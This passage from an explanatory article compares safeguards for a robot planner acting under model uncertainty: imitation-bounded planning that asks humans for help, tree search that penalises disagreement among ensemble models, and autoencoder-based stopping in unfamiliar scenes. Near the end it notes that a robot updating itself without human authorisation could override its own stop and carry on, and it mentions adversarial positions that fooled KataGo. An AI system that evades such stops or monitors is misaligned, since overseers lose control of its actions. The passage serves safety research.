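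| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive round the pallets | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Take another aisle | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Push the pallets | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

A planner that stays close to the average probabilities can push the pallets with certainty and incur a penalty of about 2.5 nats. If it stays close to the lowest probabilities instead, the penalty for pushing them is infinite. The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

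The guarantee holds as long as the true model of the driver stays in the set. The agent's penalty is then at least as strict as one based on the driver's real behaviour. The set may have to be large to keep the true model in it. If that model starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers want 99 per cent confidence, the cut-off for relative weight must be below one in 100 million.

When the plausible models disagree about everything, the agent may have no action available and have to ask for help and wait. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda showed earlier that such requests become rare in the long run. The limit may also rule out plans that are better than anything a person would do. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build the imitator. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards it, but are reluctant to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic, unless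 there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Tree search that penalises disagreement

In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble for tasks where the agent must learn only from recorded data. They train several models on the same records and give them equal initial weights. During the search, each imagined step updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so the planner relies more on models that fit the current run.

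The search also lowers the reward for each imagined step to

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{std}_i\left[r_i+\gamma\,Q(s'_i,a')\right]$$

where *r_i* and *s′_i* are model *i*'s predictions of the reward and the next state, *a′* is the learned policy's next action, *Q* is the value function and std is the standard deviation across the models. In a simplified example, five models value pushing the pallets at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and all value driving round at 0.5. Pushing has the higher average, 0.6, but its standard deviation is 0.37. With λ at 1, its penalised value is 0.23 and the robot drives round. With λ at 0.2, the value is 0.53 and the robot pushes.

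A second restriction comes from how the search finds actions. As visits build up, it gradually adds new actions drawn from the learned policy, so an action that the policy almost never takes will seldom enter the tree.

Chen and colleagues prove that with enough simulations, the search's estimate approaches the best achievable value in the penalised model, apart from an error from the value function. Deeper search reduces this error slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a depth of 10 steps, about 90 per cent of the value function's largest error could remain.

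The method averaged 80.25 on 12 simulated robot tasks, compared with 76.50 for the best earlier method. It scored highest on five of the tasks among the methods in the main comparison. More than half of its lead in average score came from one task, in which a one-legged robot learned from records of random movements. A planner from the MuZero family did much worse on the recorded data, although it used far more computation.

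The method also did well at controlling the hot gas in a simulated fusion reactor. The table shows the average tracking error over three tasks, where lower is better.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.6 |
| Weighted models without tree search | 28.0 |
| CQL, a standard method without a model | 60.5 |
| Earlier model-based method it builds on | 71.0 |

The simulator was itself a model learned from reactor data, so these results don't show how the method would control a real reactor. On the robot tasks, removing the penalty lowered average performance.

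Chen and colleagues used tree search only in training. The finished agent acts from a learned policy, and they tested it on the tasks its data came from. The experiments therefore support penalising disagreement between the models when learning from limited data, but provide little evidence about a planner that searches in a new building. Like the ensemble repair by Chang and colleagues, the penalty misses any mistake that all the models share.

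### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

A simpler safeguard leaves the planner unchanged and stops the robot when its surroundings look unfamiliar. The earlier proposal from *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* uses an autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. If the reconstruction error is too large, a simpler controller takes over and stops the robot.

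No theorem supports the proposal, and the discussion of it included no test results. An obvious drawback is that a robot moved to a new building may stop immediately. The suggested remedy is to add the unfamiliar scenes to the training data, with people authorising each update. Without this authorisation, a robot that had left the factory could halt, learn that the outdoors is normal, and carry on.

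Even if the data covered every possible code, the earlier objection would still hold that a new machine can look familiar and yet call for new behaviour. The network may give a new situation the same code as a familiar one that calls for a different response. For example, a pallet with glass behind it may get the same code as a pallet with nothing behind it. The ring positions that defeated KataGo might also have passed a check for familiar codes, since they consist of ordinary stones in mostly ordinary local patterns.

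The check can also come too late for a planner. In the proposal, each input includes the robot's sensor readings and its previous output, so an unusual command could trigger a stop only after the robot had issued it. Designers could instead check the planned action and its predicted result before the robot moves. That would catch a first push if the autoencoder treated the combination of pallets and pushing as new. But the check would still depend on the robot's prediction, which may look normal even when it is wrong.
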